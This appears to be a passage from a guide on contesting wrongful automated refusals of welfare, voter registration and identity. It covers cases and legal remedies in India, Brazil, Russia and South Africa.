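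A review in Haryana gave a very different result. The state's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners it had removed using its Family ID database, or about 70%, were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective. Many of Haryana's errors were easier to disprove because the database listed living people as dead. One 102-year-old man held a wedding procession to show that he was alive. The difference between 7.5% and 70% is a good reason not to apply one state's error rate to another.

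### Telangana's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told Al Jazeera that home visits had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. He called Samagra Vedika transparent and accountable, and said departments that tested it on samples found "very high levels of accuracy". The government has said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and that it has corrected most of these errors.

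The argument about corruption is serious, because officials who visit households can demand bribes from poor families or accept them from rich ones. The Act also limits how many people each state can cover, so a family that cheats may take the place of one that qualifies. But Telangana could use a match as a reason to visit a household and cancel its card only after the visit.

The accuracy figures are less convincing. Ranjan told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the system's efficiency in filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84% to as much as 95%. This measures how many ineligible applicants the software catches, not how many eligible ones it refuses, so a program that refused everybody would score 100%. Ranjan also said that Al Jazeera had found a single wrongly excluded applicant, although the state's own review had approved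 more than 15,000 applications. Telangana used the same system for new cards in 2024, while Masood's case was still before the Supreme Court.

### Ration cards without an Aadhaar link

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the eastern state of Jharkhand, died in September 2017 after officials cancelled her family's ration card because nobody had linked it to Aadhaar, the national identity number. Her family said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria. Her mother, Koili Devi, then petitioned the Supreme Court in *Koili Devi v Union of India*, a case about ration card cancellations across the country.

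A missing Aadhaar link is weaker evidence than the false match in Bee's case, which would have been a good reason to refuse her if it had been correct. A card without an Aadhaar number may be fake, but it may also belong to a family that lives far from an enrolment centre or whose number a clerk mistyped. The state cannot infer the family's income from the missing number.

The petitioners' lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, who also argued the Telangana case, said that governments had cancelled about 30 million cards in this way. The Court at first asked the states mainly about their complaint systems. In March 2021 it called the matter too serious to treat as an ordinary dispute and asked the central and state governments to also answer the allegations about cancelled cards. The central government denied that it had deprived people of food because they lacked Aadhaar, and pointed to the complaint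 routes in the Act. In October 2017 it had told the states not to remove eligible households for lack of Aadhaar. The Court does not appear to have published a final judgment, so a family that loses its card today can rely more on the 2017 instruction than on the case.

Telangana attributed its cancellations to a central directive, but the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told Parliament that the states are responsible for identifying ineligible cards. The ministry also said it has no data on how many cards the states have cancelled because of electronic identity checks. Without that data, the central government can't easily know whether the states follow the 2017 instruction.

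### Complaining under the food security law

The National Food Security Act requires each state to have a grievance officer for every district, who hears complaints from people who have not received the grain they are entitled to. Anyone dissatisfied with the officer's decision can appeal to the State Food Commission, which can also start its own inquiries. The commission can summon witnesses and demand documents as a civil court can. In a case like Bee's, it could order the department to produce the vehicle record, which she had to trace with a charity's help. The commission can also fine an official up to 5,000 rupees (about $60) for failing, without reasonable cause, to provide relief that the district officer recommended. The Act also promises a cash allowance to entitled people who do not get their grain.

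These routes work better for a cardholder whose ration shop hands over less than it owes than for a family whose card the state has cancelled. The grievance officer may reply that someone without a card is not entitled to anything. A 2015 central government order on the ration system does let people appeal the refusal or cancellation of a card within 30 days of receiving the decision. But families in Telangana often received no decision, and may have learned of the cancellation only when the shop turned them away. They can argue that the 30 days have not begun, and should ask in writing for the decision and the record it was based on.

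### From Bihar's forms to West Bengal's flags

In June 2025 the Election Commission announced a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls, starting in the state of Bihar. Every voter had to return a form, and those not on the 2003 roll also had to send documents. The roll shrank from 78.9 million names to 74.2 million, according to the judgment by Kant (2026) in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*. The draft roll left out about 6.5 million people because the Commission had no form from them. It recorded 2.2 million as dead, 3.6 million as moved or not found, and 0.7 million as registered more than once. Local officers did this work by going from house to house, so most of these removals were probably not automated.

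Software became more important when the revision moved to other states that autumn. The Commission now tried to link each voter to a roll from the early 2000s, directly or through a relative, and its software flagged entries with a "logical discrepancy". In *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India*, an order of 19 January 2026, the Supreme Court recorded that about 14 million people in West Bengal had been sent notices to verify their documents. The flags accounted for about 13.6 million of them. Other counts range from 12.5 million to 16.3 million, partly because the Commission changed the list over time.

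The discrepancies listed in the Court's order include a mismatch in the father's name, a gap of more than 50 years between a voter and a parent, a gap of less than 40 years between a voter and a grandparent, and more than six children linked to one person. The Week's *SIR SC directs EC to display names on 'logical discrepancies' list* (2026) adds a gap of less than 15 years between a voter and a parent. Some of these could reveal a stranger falsely linked to someone else's family, but they also occur in ordinary families. If a woman had a daughter at 19, and that daughter had a child at 19, the software would flag the grandchild because the gap between grandmother and grandchild is only 38 years.

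Spelling caused the same difficulty as in Telangana. Alt News found that the software had trouble with pairs such as "Mondal" and "Mandal". Any Bengali clerk would know that Banerjee is the English form of Bandopadhyay. Krishnan recounts in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that Kalyan Banerjee, a member of parliament, told the Court that his son had to prove his eligibility because of this difference in names.

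Election officers were supposed to consider each flagged case before sending a notice. The Reporters' Collective found that they did not have time to do this and instead printed and signed notices in bulk. The only explanation in some notices was that the system had detected "anomalies". In August 2026 someone filed an information request for the definition of a logical discrepancy, and the Commission replied that it did not have this information but that state election offices might, according to The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes ‘logical discrepancy’ in SIR*.

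### Hearings before deletions

When the software flagged voters, they received a notice and could produce documents at a hearing; the software did not delete them automatically. In its January order the Supreme Court strengthened this procedure. The Commission had to display the names of flagged voters at village, block and ward offices, and give people ten more days after that to respond. Voters could send a representative, including a political party's local agent. Officials had to hear them when they submitted their documents, and could certify that they had received the papers and held the hearing. The Court gave similar directions for Tamil Nadu ten days later.

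In February the Court went further and assigned West Bengal's unresolved cases to judicial officers, citing a "trust deficit", according to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*. About 8 million flagged cases still needed verification. The Court calculated that 250 judges, each deciding 250 cases a day, would take about 80 days to decide 5 million of them, so it allowed the Calcutta High Court to bring in junior judges and officers from two other states.

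The judicial officers finished in about six weeks. By 13 April they had decided 6,004,852 of 6,006,675 objections, according to the Supreme Court's order in *In Re* (2026), in which the Court praised an "otherwise impossible task". Verdictum's *West Bengal SIR| Supreme Court Directs Uniform Procedure For Appellate Tribunals* mentions 500 judicial officers, and 200 from the neighbouring states. If 700 officers worked eight hours every day for six weeks, each decided about 200 cases a day, with less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be long enough to read a school certificate, but not to listen to a person explain their family relationships. Independent officers did review the objections, but their review was very limited.

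The order of 13 April does not state how many voters the officers removed. Shyam Divan, a lawyer for the petitioners, told the Court a week earlier that the exclusion rate was 55%, which would mean about 3.3 million people. West Bengal's roll shrank by 8.39 million names in total, or 10.9%, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*. That total also includes people whom the Commission recorded as dead, moved or registered twice, so it cannot all be attributed to the software.

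### Appeals that outlast elections

On 10 March the Supreme Court ordered that appeal tribunals be set up under former High Court judges, as Rediff's *SC orders independent tribunals for Bengal voter list appeals* (2026) reported. Nineteen of them began work on 13 April. The Court said the tribunals must have access to the records and must tell people why officers had excluded them, and could consider a certificate that an officer had overlooked. These rules are much better than those of South Africa's grant tribunal, which could not consider new evidence.

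The results seem better too. *West Bengal SIR* (Jain, 2026) reports that in August lawyers told the Court that more than 90% of the decided appeals had gone in favour of excluded voters. The tribunals may have heard the strongest or most urgent cases first, so this does not prove that 90% of all the exclusions were wrong. The figure is still worrying because judicial officers had already checked these decisions.

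But few people have got that far. In September the Commission told the Court that more than 3.7 million appeals were pending and the tribunals had decided less than 3%, Jain reports. They had decided about 100,000 in five months, and at that rate the rest would take 15 years. Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR* that the Court had said in August that the tribunals should finish before the 2029 parliamentary election at the latest. Four judges have since resigned from the tribunals.

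Excluded voters also had to wait behind people seeking to remove others from the rolls. The Court heard in August that about 80% of the appeals challenged someone's inclusion. If that share also applied in September, about 740,000 appeals came from excluded voters and about 3 million from people objecting to others. On 23 November, two weeks before the municipal elections on 7 December, the Court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters first and ordered more tribunals. Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* put the backlog at around 2.2 million by then, about 1.5 million below the September total. The tribunals can hardly have decided that many appeals in two months, so the two totals probably count different things.

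All this came too late for the state election in the spring. The Court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending, and ordered the Commission to add only those who had won by certain cut-off dates. A lost vote cannot be restored later, unlike a grant, which an agency can pay in arrears.

People whom the Commission marks as absent, moved, dead or duplicated have even less protection. According to Supreme Court Observer, they have no appeal process, and local officers have told them to register again as new voters. This may be quicker than an appeal, but it requires people who have voted for decades to declare that they are applying for the first time. In Delhi, 4,756,722 people, or about a third of the electorate, were missing from the draft roll, and petitioners there want a separate procedure to restore previously registered voters. In the Bihar judgment, the Supreme Court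 said that people wrongly removed on these grounds could seek judicial review, which is expensive.

### The Election Commission's case

The Commission argues that the rolls had become unreliable after two decades of migration, urban growth and unreported deaths, and that they included non-citizens. It says the revision gives people notice, a hearing and a right of appeal before any removal becomes final. A roll with dead and duplicate voters does make fraud easier, and an authority that could remove names only after individual complaints would never clean it.

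In May 2026 the Supreme Court accepted this for Bihar. Chief Justice Surya Kant held that being on the roll creates a presumption that a voter is eligible, but that the Commission may test it. In the Court's view, asking voters for documents does not reverse the burden of proof. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that voters without documents lose their place even if the Commission has no evidence against them. But the Court also said that the Commission needs "cogent material" to disturb an existing entry. Voters in West Bengal can reasonably argue that a different spelling of Mondal is not cogent material.

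The Commission's lawyer later told the Court that the Court had examined and upheld every step of the revision. Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* reports that the judges disagreed on 28 October, saying they had never ruled on whether the logical-discrepancy category was lawful and had allowed it in West Bengal only as an interim measure. A month earlier they had raised concerns about machine-generated notices in Delhi and asked the Commission to consider whether its software needed more filters. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission had told the Court its program for finding duplicate voters was too defective to use, then switched it back on without the field checks that its manual required.

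An error in one of these rolls can now spread to the other. In August 2026 people in West Bengal complained to the Supreme Court that they had lost their rations after the Commission removed them from the voter roll, and the judges sent them to the Calcutta High Court, Roy reports. In Telangana, where the voter revision is due to end on 22 December, the Commission accepts a family certificate that the state issues solely from its ration-card database. Petitioners have asked the High Court there to stop this, arguing that ration data cannot prove that someone is eligible to vote, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026). Families whom Samagra Vedika wrongly excluded from that database presumably cannot get the certificate and will need another document.

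## Contesting an automatic benefit refusal in Brazil and Russia

In 2025, software at INSS, Brazil's social security agency, refused an 11-year-old's claim for a survivor's pension because of a badly designed question. An adult applied on the child's behalf and said so on the online form. The next question was "What is your relationship to the deceased?", and the adult gave their own relationship, "child over 21". The software refused the claim because adult children normally don't qualify. INSS's internal auditors describe the case in *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026) and conclude that the software would have handled such a claim properly only if the adult had given an untrue answer.

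### How INSS decides without an official

People usually apply through the Meu INSS app. They fill in their personal details and answer questions about the benefit, such as whether they have worked on a farm or can prove a relationship. The software compares the application with CNIS (the national register of jobs, wages and contributions) and other government databases.

INSS calls each combination of answers, attachments and database results a "scenario" and links it to an action. If a new application fits a scenario, the software grants the benefit, requests more documents or refuses the claim. Other applications go to an official. INSS uses machine learning to find groups of similar claims that it could automate, but the decision on each claim follows fixed rules.

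The auditors found 536 active scenarios for the six types of benefit they examined. INSS had no document describing them all, and its database gave only an abbreviation and a name for each. An official may therefore be unable to look up the rule behind a refusal, even though a rule engine's refusals should be easy to explain.

The software can refuse a claim instantly, as it did for Josélia de Brito, the farm worker whom the system listed as a man. The auditors also mention cases in which it closed the claim after 10 or 20 days.

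INSS decided 23% of claims automatically in 2023, up from 10% in 2021, and aimed to reach 50% by 2026, according to O Popular. It later set a target of 55% for the end of 2025. Grupo JML reports that in June 2026 the federal audit court, TCU, saw no significant progress towards 50%. INSS counts refusals as well as grants, so it can get closer to its target by refusing more people automatically.

In the first half of 2025 the software decided 543,419 claims for the six benefits and refused 280,231 of them, or 52%. Officials handle different cases, so this rate does not prove that the software is stricter than they are. O Popular reports that monthly refusals across all benefits rose from 401,500 in 2021 to 668,600 in early 2026, while grants rose from 396,300 to 683,800. The share of refusals therefore fell slightly, from 50.3% to 49.4%.

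### When the answers decide the claim

The auditors examined 261 automatic refusals of pensions and similar benefits. In 110 of them, the result depended on answers that conflicted with the applicant's own documents or with CNIS. One applicant, for example, had apparently declared a one-year-old to be legally emancipated. The problem was worst for survivors' pensions, where such answers decided 46 of 60 refusals.

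Some people answered that they had no documents proving a relationship with the deceased, then uploaded such documents. The software did not examine the files or send them to an official, because their answer had already decided the claim.

Maternity pay applications have a similar problem. Applicants must say whether they stopped working from the birth, and a "no" leads to immediate refusal without a check against CNIS. Two women in the sample answered "no" although CNIS showed that they were off work. One applied again, and an official granted the benefit. The other did not qualify anyway, because she was not insured at the time. Her case shows why not all 110 refusals should be counted as wrongful exclusions. With consistent answers, some of these applicants would have received the benefit, but others would only have had their claims sent to an official or been asked for documents. CGU,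 the federal comptroller, had already criticised the maternity question in 2023.

Applicants for a pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome had to answer the question "Did you opt for B60?" B60 is the agency's internal code for this pension. In 24 of 36 refusals that the auditors examined, the applicant had answered "no" and so declined the pension.

The software also sometimes breaks the agency's own rules. One applicant declared farm work from January 2005 to June 2025. Government databases confirmed just over 11 of those years. Another five needed proof, and would have brought the total above the 15 years that a rural pension requires. INSS's rules require an official to examine unconfirmed farm work and allow the official to ask for documents. The software refused the claim without an official's examination or a request for documents.

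### Refusals without individual reasons

The refusal letters can mislead people about what went wrong. INSS told some applicants for survivors' pensions that "the documents presented" did not prove their relationship, although nobody had looked at the documents. This wording could affect many people, since INSS's *Transparência Previdenciária* (2026) lists lack of proof of a partnership as a main reason for refusing survivors' pensions. People too young for an old-age pension got a standard phrase about the 2019 pension reform that did not mention their age. In the Zika cases, the files contained no reason for the refusal.

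A claimant can cite INSS's own rules to contest such a letter. One regulation requires clear reasons that state which legal conditions the person met or failed to meet, and under it the system's stock justification is insufficient. Another regulation allows INSS to leave the benefit system's reports out of the file after an automatic refusal. The auditors found the two regulations inconsistent. Of the 261 files, 241 lacked some of the reports that the general rules require.

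Judges have ordered INSS to add the missing reports, including the periods of work and the wages it used. Federal courts have also ordered the agency to reopen claims and give a reasoned decision where it had ignored a person's documents. People usually seek these orders through a *mandado de segurança*, a fast court action for those who already have complete written evidence, and they have 120 days to file it. The action can make the agency read a widow's documents, but the agency may still refuse the pension. Brazil's highest courts do not seem to have decided whether using a stock phrase is enough to make an automatic refusal void.

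### Correcting the record and applying again

Applying again is usually best if the mistake is simple, such as the wrong sex in de Brito's record, but the person should correct CNIS first. A representative should answer every question for the person who will receive the benefit. Anyone with farm work or public service missing from CNIS should also add the dates to the list of jobs on the form. The auditors found that answering "yes" to a question about such work, or uploading proof of it, did not change the result if the list was incomplete.

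The 30-day wait before a new application, which Anota Manaus reports, may not apply to everyone. The auditors found someone who had applied ten times in six months, which would be impossible for a single benefit with a 30-day wait after each refusal. However, federal public defenders complained about the wait in 2023 and said INSS would not reopen a refused claim to correct it. The agency now reopens some claims automatically, but only when its systems have failed to exchange data properly, not when the software has misjudged whether someone qualifies.

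Applying again can also cost the claimant money, because retirement pensions normally start from the date of the application. A farm worker who applied in January 2025 and again in March would lose two months' pension even if the second claim succeeded. At the 2025 minimum wage of R$1,518, which most rural pensioners receive, that is R$3,036.

Of the 261 people in the auditors' sample, 78 applied again, and 15 of them had obtained the benefit by the time of the audit. An official made the decision in all 15 cases. This is strong evidence that a new application is most likely to succeed if a person decides it, though some of the other claims may still have been pending.

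The TCU's figures are more encouraging. Anota Manaus reports that 37% of the refused claims in the TCU's sample later succeeded through a new application, 27% through a review and 13% in court. The total, 77%, is far higher than the roughly one in nine automatic refusals that the TCU judged wrong, so these percentages probably cover only the wrongful refusals. If so, claimants most often got a wrongful refusal corrected by applying again.

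But reaching an official does not guarantee a careful decision. According to Correio da Manhã, INSS staff earn no extra productivity points for explaining a refusal properly. The TCU minister Aroldo Cedraz warned that this may push them towards refusing, which can look quicker.

People who apply again may also have to wait longer. Claims used to count as late after 45 days, whatever the benefit. Gercina (2026), in *INSS adotará prazo maior para análise de pedidos de BPC e outros*, reports that INSS plans longer deadlines for several benefits. This will reduce the number of claims counted as late without speeding up any decisions.

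### Appealing to the social security council

A refused applicant has 30 days to appeal, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Previdência Social* (Rocha and Oliveira, 2025). Brazil's general procedure statute allows ten. The appeal goes to the Social Security Appeals Council (CRPS), which belongs to the social security ministry rather than to INSS. Under the rules in MPS (2026), the council has 29 appeal boards, with four chambers and a full council above them. Representatives of the government, employers and workers sit on the boards.

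An appeal costs nothing and needs no lawyer. The council's procedural rules (CRPS, 2022) are meant to grant people the most advantageous benefit. An appeal therefore suits someone like the widow whose documents nobody read, because the board can read them. If she wins, she can keep the date of her original application.

The main drawback of an appeal is the average wait of 278 days, which is too long for someone with no other income unless the amount at stake from the first application is large. Starting a lawsuit over the same claim also ends the appeal, so a claimant cannot pursue both at once.

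### Going to a federal court

Brazil's Supreme Court requires people to apply to INSS before suing over a new benefit, but they can sue after an automatic refusal without appealing it first. They can also sue if INSS misses its deadline or is well known to reject claims like theirs.

In October 2025 the Superior Court of Justice held that if an application contains enough to examine but not enough to grant the benefit, INSS must ask the person for the missing documents. If INSS does not ask, the person can sue, and the judge can date the benefit from the original application. The farm worker with five unconfirmed years could therefore have a good case. But the court also held that someone who applied without even minimal documents cannot sue over the refusal, so that person should apply again with evidence.

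Brazil's federal small-claims courts hear cases worth up to 60 minimum wages, or R$91,080 in 2025. Judges can hear witnesses, which helps people who have farmed for decades but have few documents to prove it. Arrears within that limit are paid outside the slower queue for larger government debts. In 2025, one batch of such payments covered 236,603 people, including some public servants, according to Itabira Online. Rocha and Oliveira write that INSS has 45 days after a judgment to start paying a pension, or 15 days if the judge has made an urgent order.

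Claimants often win in court. A TCU survey found that 71% of first-instance federal cases about contribution-based pensions succeeded between 2014 and 2017. In the state of Goiás, courts granted 72% of rural old-age pensions. These figures predate most of the automation and cover only people who chose to sue, so they do not measure the software's errors. But they do mean that an INSS refusal is weak evidence that a court would also refuse.

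Claimants win 71% of cases, which would not happen if most were frivolous. Lawyers' fees may still explain some lawsuits, and the head of the Superior Court of Justice once blamed the volume of cases on an industry of lawyers, according to Informe Manaus' *Justiça e União promovem ação conjunta para reduzir judicialização de benefícios previdenciários*. Litigation is an expensive way to correct mistakes. In 2016 the average first-instance case cost the public R$3,734, compared with R$894 for an application to INSS.

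People who cannot afford a lawyer can ask the Federal Public Defender (DPU) for free help. This is especially useful for appealing a small-claims judgment, which requires a lawyer. An Informe Manaus article, apparently from 2019, put the DPU's caseload at about 1.8 million social security cases. The DPU does not have an office in every town with a federal court, so many rural claimants have to use a private lawyer, a union or a contact like de Brito's.

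### Collective cases

Prosecutors and public defenders can also sue on behalf of everyone affected by a practice. Such cases have forced INSS to change its procedures. According to the TCU survey, orders in collective cases led the agency to grant 99,256 benefits without a medical examination between 2014 and 2016.

In the best-known agreement, reached in November 2020 as part of a Supreme Court case, INSS and federal prosecutors set deadlines for deciding claims. Brasil de Fato reported that more than a million people had then been waiting over 45 days for their claims to be examined. The agreement allowed 30 days for maternity pay, 60 for survivors' pensions and 90 for most retirement pensions. It does little for people whom the software wrongly refuses, since an instant refusal meets every deadline. A collective case about the maternity question or the unread documents could help more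 of them, because one change to the form would prevent the same mistake in thousands of claims.

### The emergency grant of 2020

Brazil had already issued automatic refusals on a much larger scale. In April 2020 it created Auxílio Emergencial, a pandemic grant of R$600 a month for informal workers and unemployed people. The grant reached about 68 million people that year. Dataprev, the state company that also built the INSS app, checked applicants against CNIS and other federal databases.

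Many of the records were out of date. A waiter who lost his job in March could still appear as employed in April. Some people appeared ineligible because an old record still listed them as public employees. At first, applicants who disagreed with a refusal could request a new check through the app but could not submit documents.

Refused applicants turned to the federal small-claims courts, and public bodies brought collective cases. In the state of Alagoas, the public defenders (DPU) and federal prosecutors (MPF) jointly asked a federal court for an urgent order against the government and Caixa, the state bank that paid the grant. In June 2020 the Ministry of Citizenship agreed with the DPU on a way to contest refusals out of court. Defenders could send the ministry a document that contradicted the database, such as the page of an applicant's work booklet that recorded a dismissal.

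The agreement was an improvement because it let a document outweigh an outdated record. SRD applicants in South Africa were still asking for this six years later. But the agreement depended on the defenders, who could not represent everyone refused by a system of that size. It also came more than two months after the grant began, a long wait for people who needed the money for food.

### Russia's unified child benefit

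In January 2023, Russia replaced a number of separate payments with a unified child benefit. It supports pregnant women and families with children under 17 if their income per person is below the regional subsistence minimum. Parents usually apply through the state services portal. The Social Fund, which administers pensions and benefits, then collects most of the information itself from the tax service, the property register, the traffic police and other bodies. It normally decides within ten working days, or up to 30 if data arrive late. It is unclear how closely its officials examine the results, so some of these decisions may not be fully automated.

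A family can lose the whole benefit because of a small error. Suppose two parents with two children earn 816,000 roubles a year, or 17,000 per person a month, in a region where the minimum is 18,000. The father's employer reports an 80,000-rouble bonus to the tax service twice. The family's recorded income rises to 896,000 roubles, or about 18,667 per person a month, so the Fund refuses the claim.

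Too little recorded income can also lead to a refusal. Adults in the family must generally have earnings or an accepted reason for having none, such as caring for a small child. A mother whose employer never reported her wages may therefore fail this test. The Fund also checks property, so a car the family has sold can count against them if the buyer never registered it.

In the bonus example, the father should ask his employer to correct the report, then send the Fund a complaint with a new income certificate. Applying again may be quicker, but the benefit then generally starts in the month of the new application. A successful complaint can preserve the earlier start date.

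A prosecutor can demand the Fund's file and formally require it to correct a violation, at no cost to the family. Prosecutors can also sue for people who cannot do so themselves because of age, illness or a similar reason. A court that finds the refusal unlawful may only order the Fund to reconsider the application, so the family needs the tax record to be correct by then.

Little public evidence exists on how often the Fund wrongly refuses this benefit or how often families successfully contest a refusal. Regional prosecutors publish short notices about families who received money after they intervened. These show that a complaint to a prosecutor can work, but prosecutors have little reason to publicise the complaints they rejected, and the notices rarely identify which record was wrong. A family should therefore not let the three-month deadline for going to court pass while relying on a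 prosecutor alone.

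## Restoring an identity that is blocked or cannot be verified

Unlike the Russian parents with the double-counted bonus, who could prove their identity, some people lose a benefit because the software does not recognise them, lists them as dead or finds a block on their identity number. These failures need different remedies, but they can look the same at the counter because the machine rejects the person and the clerk may not know why.

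The remedy a person needs depends on why the identity was blocked or could not be verified. A mason with worn fingertips has a correct record and a valid number, so he needs another way to prove his identity, ideally while he is still at the shop. A pensioner whom the registry lists as dead needs the registry and every agency that copied the entry to correct it, even if her fingerprints match. A man whose number the state has blocked because it suspects fraud needs to learn what the suspicion is and have someone decide whether it is justified.

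### A fingerprint check at a ration shop

In most Indian ration shops, a machine has to confirm the buyer's identity through Aadhaar before the dealer hands over any grain. The check has five steps:

1. The dealer enters the ration card number, and the machine lists the family members whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to the card.
2. One of them selects their name and puts a finger on the scanner.
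3. The machine encrypts the scan and sends it, with the Aadhaar number, to the central database of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar.
4. The database compares the scan with the prints stored under that number and returns "yes", or "no" with an error code.
5. After a "yes", the machine shows how much grain the family can buy, records the sale and prints a receipt.

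Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a strict matching threshold will wrongly reject some people. The check can also fail because nobody linked the person's Aadhaar number to the card, or because the shop has no mobile signal.

The dealer can try again with another finger or another member of the family. Some shops have an iris scanner, and some let people use a one-time password sent to the phone number registered with Aadhaar. If these methods fail, central government instructions from October 2017 require the dealer to supply the grain against the ration card and other proof of identity, and to record the sale in a register of exceptions.

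Having several fallbacks helps less than it seems to, because the same problem can defeat more than one attempt. If a scanner rejected a genuine finger one time in five and each attempt were independent, only one person in 125 would fail three times in a row. But a mason's fingers are just as worn on the third attempt as on the first, and the password needs the same mobile network as the scanner. The paper register works without a signal, a phone or a readable finger. It is also the easiest fallback for a dishonest dealer to abuse, by inventing customers and selling their grain, so officials have a reason to discourage its use.

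### The experiment in Jharkhand

The best evidence on the effects of these checks comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studied their introduction in Jharkhand. The state randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to start biometric checks first, while people in the other 45 could still collect grain without one. About 15 million beneficiaries lived in the study area. The researchers surveyed just under 4,000 households about the food they received and compared the answers with the amounts the government had sent to the shops. The difference is leakage, food that leaves the government's stores but never reaches a household.

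The biometric check alone did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much food as before, at slightly more cost and trouble. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the experiment received 10% less.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. If a dealer received five tonnes and recorded sales of four, the next delivery was four. Deliveries fell by more than a third in the sub-districts that had started the checks first. About two-thirds of that fall was a reduction in leakage, and the rest was food that real households stopped receiving. A dealer who had already sold the fifth tonne illegally could pass the shortage on to customers. The state abandoned the deductions within months.

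Muralidharan and his co-authors estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during these reforms. They attribute much of the harm to how the state managed the change rather than to biometric checks themselves. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. called an earlier summary of the findings misleading and argued that the brief period of deductions did not change their diagnosis of "pain without gain".

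The critics are right about the biometric check, which the experiment tested by random assignment. The evidence on the deductions is weaker because the state introduced them everywhere at once, though it is hard to see what else could have cut leakage so sharply in the same month. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in Andhra Pradesh, supports their point about management. Biometric smartcards for public-works wages and pensions reduced leakage there without excluding more people, and officials could still pay someone whose card or fingerprint failed. In an essay on both programmes, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar make five policy suggestions and put safeguards first.

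### The Supreme Court on failed checks

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four votes to one, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*. The petitioners had argued that failed fingerprint checks deprived people of food they were entitled to. The majority considered this unproven, and refused to strike down a system that served hundreds of millions of people just because it might exclude some of them. It relied on the government's instructions about exceptions and on the Attorney General's assurance that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed. It also ordered that no child should lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number.

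Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act, partly because of how Parliament had passed it. He cited the government's Economic Survey, which reported authentication failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. He wrote that people's rights and dignity could not depend on algorithms or probabilities.

Someone may fail twice and then succeed, so the 49% figure does not measure how many people went without food. But the assurance the majority relied on was no better as evidence, because a central database records failed scans, not whether the person went home without food. The assurance is still useful to people at the counter, because the Court upheld the system partly on the strength of the state's promise of a fallback. A dealer or official who refuses one undermines the legal basis for the system.

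The Court went further for disabled people in 2025. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch in July 2023, and staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which her injuries made impossible. Blinking is a "liveness" test, meant to show that the camera is filming a living person and not a photograph. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, told the Court that its rules did not require blinking and that staff could ask varied questions instead.

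The Supreme Court of India joined her case with that of Amar Jain, who is blind. In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), it held that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued 20 directions. Regulators must provide alternatives to blinking, accept thumbprints in place of signatures and keep a paper procedure for mobile phone customers. Banks and other regulated bodies must have their systems audited for accessibility and test new apps with blind users.

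The sixteenth direction orders the authorities to set up human review of rejected applications and to give an officer the power "to override automated rejections". India's data-protection act contains no right to such a review. Simte (2025) points out in *Access Denied* that the identity checks were designed without considering disabled users, so an officer with no power to depart from them could have done little for Prasun.

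The direction covers "know your customer" checks, which people need for bank accounts and SIM cards and, according to the petitioners, for some scholarships and pensions. It applies when an accessibility problem caused the rejection, so it may not cover a mason whose worn fingertips fail a scan at a ration shop. He can still rely on the Court's reasoning, which extends to rural and elderly people and to welfare delivery, but he would be asking a judge to extend the direction to his case.

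### Living people recorded as dead

UIDAI announced in November 2025 that it had deactivated more than 20 million Aadhaar numbers belonging to people who had died. This is sensible, because someone else could use a dead person's number to claim benefits. But if even one deactivation in a thousand were wrong, more than 20,000 living people would have lost a working number.

Appearing in person is often not enough for someone wrongly recorded as dead, because the official at the counter cannot change the record. The person needs a written correction from the office that first recorded the death, with copies for every agency that stopped a payment.

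Listing a dead person as alive can be just as damaging as listing a living person as dead. In a letter published below GroundUp's *Home Affairs may no longer block your ID on a whim*, a South African widow says the authorities blocked her husband's ID number in 2010 without telling him. When he died in 2018, she received only a handwritten death certificate, and the register still listed him as alive. She could not become executor of his estate or apply for student aid for her children, who dropped out of college. This is one person's account, but it shows how a block can keep an ordinary record from being corrected.

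### South Africa's blocked identity numbers

In 2012 Phindile Mazibuko's bank warned her that somebody seemed to be impersonating her, and she reported this to South Africa's Department of Home Affairs. Mazibuko is a citizen of Eswatini and has been a permanent resident of South Africa since 1998. Officials found a second identity number linked to her name. After six years they told her that her own papers appeared to be fraudulent, and they blocked her number.

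A woman whose South African ID number was blocked sent the Department of Home Affairs university transcripts showing she was studying in Swaziland when somebody applied for a South African birth certificate in her name. The department replied that the fingerprints matched and the block would stay. It never charged her with fraud or properly explained the allegation, and she could not travel to see her family. TimesLIVE's *Court decision declaring 'blocking' of ID numbers unconstitutional lauded* reports that the department also argued that a court had no power to lift the block.

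The block came from a marker, a flag that officials place against a number in the national population register. Some markers record a death or show that two people share a number. According to the North Gauteng High Court's *P.P.M and Others v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (2024), the judgment in Mazibuko's case, a marker for a suspected illegal immigrant also blocks the number automatically. Banks, clinics and SASSA then turn the person away. The department's lawyer said the system could not place such a marker without the block. An official who flagged a number for investigation would therefore cut the person off from banking, voting and grants before anyone had investigated.

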